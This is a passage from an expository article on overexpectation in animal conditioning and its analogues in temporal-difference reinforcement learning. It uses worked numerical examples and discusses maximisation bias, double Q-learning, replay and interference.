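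That difference is fragile, because over the whole test the gap in pressing between the two sounds did not differ reliably between the groups. It differed reliably only when the analysis also took account of the order of the test trials (p = 0.034). In the salt-water group, the loss was clear on the first test trial (p = 0.032) but had vanished by the fourth, as the rats stopped pressing for either sound. The drug may also have reduced pressing in general, since the clonidine group pressed somewhat less on the first day of the pairs (p = 0.054). But a general reduction would not explain why those rats pressed more than the salt-water rats for the sound from the pair on the first test trial.

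A more direct test creates the negative error artificially. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that midbrain dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. It describes an experiment in which Chang and colleagues (2015) taught rats that each of two cues brought a fixed amount of food. They then presented the cues together and gave the rats the full sum, but briefly silenced the dopamine neurons as the food arrived. The rats later responded less to each cue, as they do after ordinary overexpectation. Because the amount of food matched the prediction, this is strong evidence that a drop in dopamine activity can cause such a loss.

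### Responses that return without retraining

The weaker response in all these experiments could arise in two ways. The compound trials might have erased part of the original learning, as when the barista's weight for a customer falls from 1 to 0.5 and no record of the 1 remains. Or the animal might still have the original learning but fail to express it. To tell these apart, an experimenter can try to bring the response back without pairing the target with the outcome again, since erased learning should not return on its own.

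Blaisdell and colleagues tried this in their second experiment, with 72 rats. All the rats first learned that the target, the companion and a third sound each predicted a shock. Two groups then received the overexpectation treatment, while a control group heard the target with a new sound before each shock. One overexpectation group then heard the companion 200 times without a shock. The other two groups heard the third sound 200 times instead, so that every rat had the same amount of extinction. No rats heard the target during this phase.

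In the test, the rats that had stopped fearing the companion were much more afraid of the target than the other overexpectation group was (F(1,66) = 18.57, p < 0.001), so losing their fear of the companion had brought back their fear of the target.

The third and fourth experiments, with 48 rats each, changed the interval between the companion and the shock. In the third, the shock at first came immediately after every sound. After the overexpectation treatment, one group received 24 trials in which five seconds separated the companion from the shock. These rats became more afraid of the target than rats for which the companion's timing had not changed (F(1,41) = 5.21, p < 0.03). The fourth experiment reversed the change. All the early training included a five-second gap, which the experimenters then removed for the companion. Fear of the target increased again (F(1,42) = 13.13, p < 0.001).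 Because a gap usually weakens conditioning, the third result might have occurred because the new timing weakened the companion's association with the shock, but that cannot explain the fourth result, where the gap was removed.

In 1999, Rescorla looked for the original learning in another way, in experiments that Blaisdell and colleagues describe. Rats learned that some lights and sounds led to sucrose and others to food pellets, and separately learned to pull a chain or press a lever for one of those foods. Normally, a cue for a particular food makes a rat work harder at whatever earns the same food. After Rescorla gave one of the sounds the overexpectation treatment, the rats visited the food cup less when they heard it. But the sound still made them work harder for the food it had predicted and not for the other food, so they had kept its connection to that food. The connection could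 still have been partly lost, because a weight that has fallen from 1 to 0.5 might also make the rats work harder. Ruling this out would require the increase in work to be as large as the one from an untreated sound.

The response can also return with time. Rescorla reported this in rats in 2006, according to Terao and colleagues, who then tested crickets. They deprived the crickets of water for three days, paired an odour with a drop of water three times, and the next day paired a visual pattern with water four times. One group then had four trials in which the odour and pattern appeared together, followed by the usual drop of water. The experimenters measured learning by recording how long each cricket spent at the trained odour and at another odour.

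The experiment that tested for recovery used three groups of about 32 crickets each. One control group received no compound trials. The other received four trials with the odour and a new pattern, matching the overexpectation group's exposure to odour and water. Twenty-five minutes after the last trial, the overexpectation group preferred the trained odour less than either control group did. A day later, its preference had risen (p < 0.05), while the control groups' preferences had not changed reliably. The recovery was partial, because the overexpectation group's preference was still weaker than that of either control group.

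A further experiment varied the number of compound trials from none to four. Three or four were enough to reduce the preference, but it recovered only in the crickets that had received four. It is hard to see why one more trial would make recovery possible, and the difference may be due to the small samples. The experimenters also did not test the crickets just before the compound trials, so the loss appears only as a difference between groups. Still, the preference recovered in both experiments that tested for it after four compound trials.

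### Three accounts of the loss and the recovery

The table compares these results with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the comparator hypothesis (the animal keeps its learning but does not fully express it), and a Kalman filter (a learner that also tracks its own uncertainty).

| Result | Rescorla-Wagner | Comparator hypothesis | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker response to the target after compound trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
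| Recovery after the companion stops predicting a shock | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery after a gap appears between companion and shock | No | Yes | Yes, if a delayed shock counts for less |
| Recovery after that gap disappears | No | Yes | No |
| No further loss after extra pairings of companion and shock | Yes | Only with an added assumption | No |
| Recovery with time alone | No | Only with an added assumption | No |

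The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't account for recovery in any of the tests because it changes a cue's weight only when that cue is present. Presenting the companion alone therefore can't affect the target, and neither can the passage of time. In a program that uses the delta rule, the lost learning is erased, because the program stores one number per input and a weight of 0.5 that used to be 1 is identical to a weight of 0.5 that was never higher.

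Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman revised the rule in 1994 by giving absent cues a negative learning rate. Suppose the target and companion both have a strength of 0.5, and the companion appears without a shock, so the error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2 for the companion and −0.1 for the absent target, the companion falls to 0.4 and the target rises to 0.55. This explains why the target recovers after the companion is extinguished, and perhaps why it recovers after the shock moves further from the companion. But moving the shock closer should, if anything, strengthen the companion and so weaken the target, which is the opposite of what Blaisdell and colleagues found.

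Theories with a separate error for each cue have trouble explaining even the original loss. Terao and colleagues point out that in Nicholas Mackintosh's theory, the update for a cue depends on the gap between the reward and that cue's own weight. The gap cannot be negative if the reward has not changed, so compound trials should increase the cue's weight or leave it the same. They reach the same conclusion about Pearce and Hall's theory, although Blaisdell and colleagues list both theories among those that can explain the basic effect. They may disagree partly because Terao and colleagues consider only the equation for positive learning in Pearce and Hall's theory.

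### The comparator hypothesis

The comparator hypothesis keeps learning and responding separate. According to Blaisdell and colleagues, three learned links determine how a rat responds to the target:

1. The target brings the shock to mind directly.
2. The target brings the companion to mind.
3. The companion brings the shock to mind.

The second and third links form an indirect route from the target to the shock. The rat responds strongly to the target if the direct route is strong compared with the indirect one. In the overexpectation group, the compound trials create a strong link between target and companion, and the companion already predicts the shock. The indirect route is therefore strong, and the rat responds less even though the direct link from target to shock is intact. In rats that heard the target alone, the cage takes the companion's place in the comparison. The cage predicts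 shocks poorly, so the indirect route is weak.

Extinguishing the companion cuts the third link, so the response to the target returns. Another part of the hypothesis is that the comparison works best when both routes lead to the same kind of shock at the same time. If the target leads the rat to expect a shock immediately and the indirect route leads it to expect one five seconds later, the indirect route interferes less. This is true whether the experimenter added the gap or removed it, so the hypothesis can explain both timing experiments.

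But the hypothesis also implies that strengthening the companion should weaken the response to the target. In the third experiment, one overexpectation group received 24 more pairings of the companion and the shock with the original timing, yet feared the target no less than rats without these extra pairings. Miller and his coworkers had already encountered this problem elsewhere, and proposed that a cue resists such interference once it produces a strong response of its own.

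In 1998, the psychologists Lattal and Nakajima noticed that this repair, which assumes that strong cues resist interference, creates a problem for the explanation of overexpectation itself. The target already produces a strong response before the compound trials begin, so the companion should not be able to suppress that response at all.

Blaisdell and colleagues answer that the two procedures affect the second link, between target and companion, differently. Pairing the companion alone with the shock strengthens the third link but weakens the second, because the target and companion no longer occur together. Compound trials strengthen the second link and keep the third strong. With enough compound trials, the interference could therefore overcome the target's resistance, which would also explain why experimenters have tended to use so many. The answer is coherent, but it allows researchers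 to adjust the assumed amount of resistance after seeing the result.

The dopamine experiment is also hard to explain with an account based only on expression. Silencing the neurons did not change how often the two cues occurred together or how much food followed them, so the three links should have been the same with and without silencing. A defender of the account would have to say that silencing changed one of the links, which would mean that the negative error affects learning. The clonidine experiment is less decisive, because the drug might have prevented the rats from learning the link between the two cues.

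The comparator hypothesis also predicts that a blocked or overshadowed cue will recover when the experimenter extinguishes its partner, but the evidence is mixed. Miller's laboratory found this recovery in several experiments, but Peter Holland reported in 1999 that he did not. Nasser and colleagues call the evidence on blocking contradictory.

### A learner that tracks its uncertainty

A barista who lowers the tip forecast for both customers after a joint visit could remember that either one might have been to blame. If customer A later comes in alone and leaves nothing, the barista could infer that the dollar from the joint visit was probably B's and raise the forecast for B.

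A *Kalman filter*, an engineering method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, does this automatically. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* applies it to conditioning. Like the delta rule, it adds the weights and corrects them with a shared error. But it also stores a variance for each weight, which measures its uncertainty about that weight, and a covariance for each pair of weights, which records how an error in one would be related to an error in the other. Let $P$ be the table of variances and covariances, $x$ the list of cues present, $w$ the weights, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the reward. On each trial the filter computes

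$$k = \frac{P x}{x^\top P x + \sigma^2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + k\,(r - w^\top x), \qquad P \leftarrow P - k\,x^\top P.$$

The list $k$ holds a learning rate for each weight, and the filter recalculates these rates on every trial. More uncertain weights get higher rates.

Suppose the weights for A and B both start at 1, each with a variance of 1 and no covariance between them, and the noise variance is 1. A and B appear together and bring a reward of 1. The prediction is 2, so the error is −1. The denominator is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so each learning rate is 1/3 and both weights fall to 2/3, which is ordinary overexpectation. The covariance also falls, to −1/3, because the trial gave information about the sum of the weights. If A turns out to be worth less than the filter's estimate, B is probably worth more.

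Next, A appears alone without a reward, so the prediction is 2/3 and the error is −2/3. The denominator is 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, which gives A a learning rate of 0.4 and B a rate of −0.2. A falls to 0.4 and B rises to 0.8, even though B was absent.

| After | Weight of A | Weight of B | Variance of A | Variance of B | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One rewarded trial with the pair | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
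| One unrewarded trial with A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

With more unrewarded trials, A's weight approaches 0 and B's returns to 1. The filter therefore reproduces the second experiment of Blaisdell and colleagues, and the negative learning rate that Van Hamme and Wasserman had to assume follows from it. The filter also blurs the distinction between erasing and suppressing, because B's weight does fall but the covariance preserves enough information to restore it. However, the filter needs much more memory, since a learner with 1,000 inputs would have to store 500,500 variances and covariances besides its 1,000 weights.

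The third experiment also fits if a shock after a gap counts for less than an immediate one, because the companion would then lose value and the target would gain. The fourth does not fit this explanation, because moving the shock closer should leave the companion's value the same or raise it. If A appears alone after the compound trial and is followed by a full reward of 1, the filter raises A to 0.8 and lowers B to 0.6, whereas the rats became more afraid of the target. By the same calculation, the target should lose more value when the companion continues to predict the shock with its original timing, but the rats in the third experiment did not show this further loss.

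Giving each cue a separate weight for each moment a shock might come would not clearly solve this. When the shock moves from five seconds after the companion to immediately after it, the companion loses its prediction for the later moment and gains one for the earlier moment. The target's prediction rises for the later moment and falls for the earlier one. Whether the rat should be more afraid overall depends on how it combines the predictions for the two moments.

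The filter does not explain recovery with time either. Letting its variances grow between trials, to represent a world that may have changed, makes it learn faster from the next trial but does not change the weights. The comparator hypothesis could explain recovery with time if animals forgot the link between target and companion faster than the link between target and outcome, but Blaisdell and colleagues do not include this difference in their account.

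To explain why the response recovers with time, Terao and colleagues favour an idea that Rescorla took from extinction. On this account, the compound trials leave the original positive association intact and add a negative one, which fades faster. A target with a positive weight of 1 and a negative weight of −0.5 would produce a response of 0.5 right after training. If the negative weight faded to −0.25 by the next day, the response would be 0.75, a partial recovery like the crickets'. Brink and colleagues also cite evidence that overexpectation weakens when the animal moves to a different place, which makes sense if the negative association depends partly on where the animal learned it. But the idea does not by itself explain why extinguishing the companion restores the response to the target, because those trials do not change the target's negative association.

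## Overexpectation in temporal-difference learning

Animals may keep some of the learning they seem to lose in compound training, but a program with one weight per feature keeps no record of its earlier weights. If the program learns by temporal differences, it also uses its prediction for one state to correct its prediction for another. An overestimate for a pair of features can therefore distort predictions for states that contain neither feature.

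### The linear TD update

A linear learner values a state $s$ at $V(s) = \sum_d w_d x_d(s)$, and its update follows from the squared TD error much as the delta rule follows from the squared error in the reward. Treat the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ as a fixed number, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, following standard practice. A small step against the slope of $\delta^2$ then gives

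$$\Delta w_d = \eta\, x_d(s)\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,] = \eta\, x_d(s)\,\delta.$$

Each active feature's weight changes by the learning rate times the TD error, which is the delta rule again when $\gamma$ is zero.

With a discount factor above zero, overexpectation can occur without a disappointing reward. Suppose customers A and B each come in alone and walk from the door to the counter, a state worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, each customer's weight at the door is 0.9. One day they come in together and walk to the same counter, where they will leave one dollar between them. The summed forecast at the door is 1.8, but the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The error is −0.9, so both weights fall even though no payment was due at that step.

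### How the overestimate spreads backwards

*Bootstrapping* means using one estimate in the target for another. It lets a learner value a state that never brings a reward itself. Animals do something similar in second-order conditioning, where they learn to respond to a cue that has only preceded another, already trained cue. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, point out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain this because it works trial by trial. Li and colleagues prove, for a constructed family of tasks, that an imperfect estimate at one stage can already train the stage before it. But bootstrapping also passes on errors in the later estimate.

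Suppose state C used to lead to A alone, where the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. C has its own feature and the correct value of 0.9. Now C leads to the compound AB, which also brings a reward of 1. A and B each have a weight of 1, so the agent initially values AB at 2. The learning rate is 0.1, and the agent updates C before AB in each episode.

| Episode | Value of AB before | Target for C | C after | A alone after |
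|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The estimated value of C rises for six episodes, peaks near 1.14, and then returns to 0.9. The true return from C was 0.9 throughout, so learning disturbed a correct value. After $n$ episodes the excess at AB is $0.8^n$, and the excess at C is $0.9\,(0.9^n - 0.8^n)$. The error at C also lasts longer, taking 43 episodes to fall below 0.01, compared with 21 at AB.

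A state D that leads to C would be disturbed later and less. Its correct value is 0.81, and its estimated value would peak at about 0.95 after fifteen episodes.

The overestimate can change what an agent does. Suppose the agent can enter either C or another state that is really worth 1. It should choose the other state, but after two exploratory visits to C it values C at 1.05, and it would choose C the next 18 times. Those visits also correct the overestimate. An underestimate can last much longer, because it keeps the agent away from the state. Once the estimated value of A alone has fallen to 0.5, an agent that can get a guaranteed reward of 0.7 elsewhere may never return to A, and so may never find out that A still brings a reward of 1.

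C's value can also become wrong a second time. If C goes back to leading to A alone, its first target is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. While A's weight climbs back towards 1, C's value falls to about 0.73 before it recovers.

An *eligibility trace* reduces the backward spread. It is a fading record of features that were active earlier in the episode, and it lets each TD error update their weights too. The trace fades by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, C still rises by 0.09 in the first episode, but the error of −1 at AB then lowers it by $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. C therefore ends every episode at 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.5$, half the disturbance remains and C peaks at about 1.02. The weights of A and B fall just as far with traces as without them.

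Many deep learners compute their targets from an older copy of the network, called a *target network*, which they update only at intervals to keep the targets stable. This makes the disturbance at C larger. If the learner in the example computed C's target with AB's value held at 2 for ten episodes, C would reach 1.49, while the current value of AB would have fallen to 1.11. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how such copies lag in DQN, a deep network that learns Q-values, on four simplified Atari games. In 97.8% of snapshots, the current network was closer to the next copy than the copy in use was.

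Convergence proofs do not rule out the loss at A and B. In the new episodes A and B always appear together, so any two weights that sum to 1 fit the data. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, prove that linear TD learning still converges in such cases to a set of weight vectors that all give the same state values. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, show how fast it converges. These theorems apply only to states that the learner keeps visiting, so they imply correct values for C and AB but not for A alone, which it no longer visits.

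### Lookup tables, shared features and networks

A lookup table stores a separate value for each state, including AB. Training on AB therefore cannot change the values of A and B, so overexpectation cannot occur. But if the program has never visited AB, the entry for AB may start at 0. C's target is then too low, and C's value falls to about 0.55 before returning to 0.9. This change of 0.35 is larger than the change of 0.24 with the linear learner.

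A neural network lies between these cases. How much an update at one state changes the forecast at another depends on the overlap of their gradients, which list how sensitive each forecast is to each weight:

$$k(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{\partial V(u)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial V(v)}{\partial w_i}.$$

A small update at $v$ with error $\delta$ changes the forecast at $u$ by about $\eta\,\delta\,k(u,v)$, where $k(u,v)$ measures the overlap between the two states. Researchers call this overlap *interference*, whether its effect is helpful or harmful. For a linear learner with features that are 0 or 1, it is the number of active features the two states share.

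Suppose the gradients stay fixed during training, which is roughly true of very wide networks. Suppose also that A and B do not overlap with each other, and that each has an overlap of 1 with itself. Let $c$ be the overlap between the pair and either cue, and $s$ the overlap of the pair with itself. If all forecasts start at zero and the network learns that A and B alone are each worth 1, its forecast for the pair is $2c$. Training on the pair until that forecast is 1 then lowers the forecasts for A and B by $c(2c-1)/s$ each.

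| Representation | $c$ | $s$ | First forecast for AB | A alone after training on AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slight overlap | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Half overlap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of A and B, rescaled to length 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Linear features | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Overexpectation occurs only if $c$ is above one half. Below that, the forecast for the pair is too low, and correcting it makes the forecasts for A and B too high. To demonstrate overexpectation, an experiment must therefore show both that states interfere with each other and that the network's forecast for the pair was too high.

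There is some evidence that networks do add. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) prove that when inputs consist of separate components, a network with fixed features can only respond to a new pair of familiar components by adding one value for each. In one of their tasks, each item has a hidden number and the network must output the sum of two items. They trained on pairs in which at least one item was worth zero, which is much like presenting each cue alone. In their worked example, the network then predicted two-thirds of the correct sum for new pairs. For two items worth 1 each, it would predict 1.33, which exceeds a reward of 1 by 0.33. A linear learner would predict 2, an excess of 1.

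The forecast falls short of the full sum because the network partly memorizes its training pairs and gives the separate components too little weight. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in trained image networks. In networks that read two handwritten digits, the shrinkage was stronger when the digits were closer together. They also prove that a network with random weights behaves like a lookup table in the limit of infinite depth. So the size of any overexpectation should depend on the architecture and the layout of the input. The study covers how predictions are added, but it doesn't test unlearning, because the networks learned by supervised training and the correct answer for a pair was always the sum.

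### Interference in deep TD learning

Experiments on Atari games suggest that TD training itself makes a network more like a lookup table. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) updated networks on one state and measured how the error changed at states up to 30 steps before or after it. Learning from bootstrapped targets helped nearby states less than a tenth as much as learning from a well-trained agent's values. Raising $\lambda$, which reduces reliance on bootstrapping, made the gradients of neighbouring states more similar. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also finds weak interference between states in agents trained by TD methods, and more in agents that learn a policy directly.

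This should limit overexpectation, but neighbouring frames of a game are not related in the same way as a pair of cues and the individual cues in it. Updates can also be harmful even when interference is weak on average. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single gradient step changed the agent's preferred action in a substantial fraction of states.

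In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) added a layer that shares value among the actions available in a state. Across 57 Atari games, it improved overall performance and greatly reduced overestimation, so sharing value between forecasts doesn't have to inflate them. This result tells us little about overexpectation, though, because much overestimation in Q-learning comes from maximisation bias, which doesn't require summing predictions.

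*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work on features that occur together. Its agent must represent three features in two dimensions, so some have to overlap. On one branch of the task, features 1 and 2 never occur together, so an agent that mostly takes this branch can let them overlap without hurting its performance. On the other branch they do occur together, and an agent that tries it confuses them, acts badly and gets less reward. It then avoids that branch, although the branch would give more reward if the agent relearned its features there.

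Shi and colleagues trained 100 networks that initially preferred the worse branch and 100 that initially preferred the better one. Only 4 of the first group ended up favouring the better branch, compared with all of the second. When the networks had 64 dimensions instead of two, every run ended up favouring the better branch. This is good evidence that features learned separately can interfere when they occur together, and that the agent's own choices can preserve the problem. But the interference corrupts the agent's actions, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether two accurate value forecasts add up to more than the reward.

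None of these experiments isolates overexpectation in a deep TD network. An experimenter could isolate it by training the network on A and B separately until both values were accurate, training it on AB with the same reward, and then testing A and B alone. A control network would receive the same number of extra updates without AB. The experimenter would also track a state such as C to measure the backward spread.

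Simpler models have been tested on the first part of this design. In *CCNLab*, Bhattasali, Tomov and Gershman compared three standard models with the results of 30 conditioning experiments. They reported that the TD model accounted for overexpectation better than the Rescorla-Wagner model did, though all three models fitted most of the experiments poorly. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) simulates overexpectation with one recurrent network per cue. The joint prediction exceeds 1 and unlearning follows, but the designers combined the networks' predictions themselves, so the model can't show whether a single network would learn to add them.

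### Replaying the single features

In *experience replay*, a program stores past transitions and trains on them again. If the stored transitions include A alone and B alone, replaying them raises the weights that joint visits have lowered. If the linear learner replays A once and B once for every new visit to AB, the earlier calculation for mixed visits shows that both weights settle around 2/3 instead of 0.5. With nine single replays for every joint visit, split evenly between A and B, they settle around 0.85.

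The replays must cover both features. If the program replays only A, weights of 1 for A and 0 for B fit both the replayed trials and the new ones. A recovers completely, but B loses all of its value, twice what it would have lost without replay.

Replay also makes C's error permanent rather than temporary, because two weights cannot fit all three states at once. With equal numbers of A, B and AB, the learner values the pair at 4/3, so C settles at 1.2. With nine single replays per joint visit, the pair stays near 1.69 and C near 1.52.

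Adding a conjunctive feature for the pair removes this conflict, as it does for mixed visits, and C returns to 0.9. Replay therefore works best when the representation can distinguish the pair from its members.

Shi and colleagues prove a related condition. If fitting and value estimates are exact, replay keeps the best action ahead of the others if that action's share of the training data exceeds the unavoidable error of a shared representation divided by the action's advantage in return. With an error of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.5, a share of more than 20% is enough. The theorem concerns errors in control, so it does not give the share needed to prevent overexpectation.

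Shi and colleagues also tested replay on two simulated robot tasks, rebalancing the stored data so that each phase of the task was better represented. For TD-MPC2, a learner that plans with a model of its environment, the average return rose from 749 to 863 on one task and from 177 to 206 on the other. For SAC, another learner, it rose from 258 to 269 on the first task, well within the variation between evaluations, and fell from 40 to 29 on the second. They caution that the gains do not show that overlapping features were the cause, since better coverage of a task can help for many reasons.

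## Other reasons why value estimates are too high or learning is lost

On a training graph, overexpectation would appear as forecasts that are too high for some inputs and falling for others. Other causes can produce similar curves. An agent that takes the highest of several noisy estimates will overestimate, a network can lose old learning while it trains on something unrelated, and sometimes the reward itself has fallen.

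### Taking the highest of several noisy estimates

*Q-learning* is a form of temporal-difference learning that learns Q-values. After an action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, its target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions because the agent is meant to take the best one. But the estimates contain errors, and the highest is likely to be an overestimate. This *maximisation bias* makes the target too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average.

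Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 1.54. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the target averages 1.39 when it should be 0. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the 1.54 figure from Smith and Winkler, along with 0.56 for two options and 0.85 for three. The bias depends on the errors differing between options. If two estimates are each equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher one is 0.5 too high on average when the errors are independent, but unbiased when the errors are always the same.

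Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias as a reason why Q-learning with neural networks often failed. They assumed that errors were spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If all $n$ actions are equally good, the target is then too high by an average of

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

The bias is smaller when one action is clearly best, so they expected less of it in board games, where few moves are good, than in navigation, where many routes are about equally good.

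One test used a simulated robot that had five actions and received a reward of 1 at its goal. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no state could be worth more than 1. Even the most successful method in the test failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. At that setting, a state one step further from the goal is worth only 2% less, so a small overestimate can make that state seem more valuable than the closer one.

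Even errors that are not random can make value estimates too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) fits a separate curve to noise-free samples of each of ten actions' values. The curves miss the true values in different places, and the maximum of the curves is too high almost everywhere. Bootstrapping then passes the excess to earlier states. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate bounds for positive and negative errors and finds that the maximum can amplify the positive ones. The difference is between upper bounds, so a particular run may not show it.

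Maximisation bias can occur even in a lookup table, where overexpectation cannot, and overexpectation can occur when there is only one action and so nothing to maximise over. The two can also combine, because taking a maximum favours overestimates, such as a forecast of 2 for a pair worth 1.

### Why a second estimator does not cure overexpectation

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposes learning two sets of Q-values from separate experience. The learner chooses an action using one set and takes that action's value from the other. In the ten-action example, the learner still picks an action that the first set overestimates, but the second set's error for that action is independent of the choice and averages zero, so the target is correct on average.

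When the actions differ in value, this *double estimator* can be too low. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and using the first set to choose between them gives the worse one a quarter of the time. The second set's estimate for the chosen action then averages 0.75, although the best action is worth 1.

A second set of weights doesn't prevent overexpectation because it makes the same mistake as the first. Suppose two linear learners train on different visits to A alone and B alone. Both learn weights of 1 and 1, so both predict 2 for the pair. If the agent can choose between the pair and an option worth 1.5, the first learner's estimates favor the pair, and the second learner also values it at 2. Taking the lower of the two estimates, as some algorithms do, still gives 2. When the pair brings a reward of 1, each learner lowers its weights for A and B. Each trains on only half the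 joint visits, so the weights take about twice as many visits to fall as they would with a single learner, but they still end at 0.5.

*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) shows that using two estimators reduces overestimation more when their errors are more independent. Double DQN, a common method, uses the delayed target network as its second estimator instead of training another network. It overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games because the delayed copy shares most of the original network's errors. Training two Q-functions that shared their hidden layers reduced overestimation in 42 games. Two separate networks reduced it further and often underestimated.

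If summing the features' predictions had caused most of the excess in those games, two separate networks of the same design should have made much the same error. Instead the excess disappeared, which points to maximisation bias, although a double estimator's own downward bias could hide a smaller excess from another cause. Removing more of the excess did not always improve play, as the fully separate networks scored lower overall than those with shared layers.

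The learning rate can also help distinguish overexpectation from overestimation caused by noise. *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias* (Chen, Schomaker and Wiering, 2021) found that in maze tasks, Q-learning with a neural network overestimated at high learning rates, which make estimates noisier, but not at low ones. In linear overexpectation, the first forecast for the pair is 2 at any stable learning rate, provided that the learner has had time to learn A and B. This evidence isn't decisive, because the study's two-network version sometimes overestimated even at very low rates.

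### Forgetting without a sum

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a severe loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. It arises from interference between inputs. Overexpectation also needs interference, but its error arises because the summed predictions exceed the reward.

Suppose a network has learned that A is worth 1. A new input, Z, does not contain A but has an overlap of 0.5 with it, where each input's overlap with itself is 1. The network's first forecast for Z is then 0.5. If no reward follows Z, training on Z until its forecast is zero also lowers the forecast for A to 0.75, so the network loses correct learning about A without ever adding two predictions.

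Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate a loss of learning with two rooms, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent must reach the bottom right corner in one room and the top left in the other. Its input always includes the room's number. A DQN agent started in the first room and moved to the second a third of the way through training. Its performance in the first room then collapsed, although nothing there had changed. A linear learner with separate features for each room did not lose any performance.

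Forgetting also occurs where there is no reward to overpredict. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares the gradient for new material with the gradient for already learned material in each parameter of a language model. The two gradients conflicted for 50–75% of parameters, and for the rest they generally agreed too weakly to prevent forgetting.

Measures of interference can detect overexpectation, but they can't distinguish it from other kinds of interference. Liu and colleagues measure how much an update changes the squared expected TD error at a state, and count an increase as interference. The barista's first joint visit would count because it raises A's squared error, but the damage that Z does to A would count too.

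This measure can also miss an error that has spread to an earlier state. If a learner values the pair at 2 and the preceding state C at 1.8, the TD error at C is zero with a discount factor of 0.9, although C is worth only 0.9. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a measure for prediction tasks that uses distance from the true values instead. That measure would catch this error, but the experimenter must know the true values.

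A third measure multiplies the gradients of the two losses, but it misses the first step of unlearning in overexpectation. When A's forecast is exactly right, its squared error is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero and the product is too. Bengio and colleagues also compute the overlap between the gradients of the forecasts themselves, which is the better measure here because it does not depend on the size of the errors.

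### When the reward has really fallen

If customer A starts tipping only fifty cents, lowering the forecast makes it more accurate, as in extinction.

A real drop in reward looks the same as overexpectation on joint visits. Suppose A and B used to tip a dollar each, and each now tips fifty cents, whether alone or together. The pair leaves one dollar, the first error is −1, and both weights fall to 0.5, just as in the overexpectation example. The two cases differ only when A comes in alone again. The error is then zero if A's tip has dropped to fifty cents, and +0.5 if A still tips a dollar, as in overexpectation.

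In reinforcement learning, a value can also fall because the agent's behaviour has changed, as when the barista greets fewer customers. An experimenter should therefore compare a state's estimated value with the discounted reward the agent receives from that state under its current policy, not with an earlier estimate. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this for DQN by running the trained agents and comparing their estimates with the discounted rewards the agents received.

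### Measurements that separate the causes

Four measurements help separate these causes: the prediction for each part alone, the first error on joint inputs, the effect of averaging several learners, and the effect of adding a conjunctive feature.

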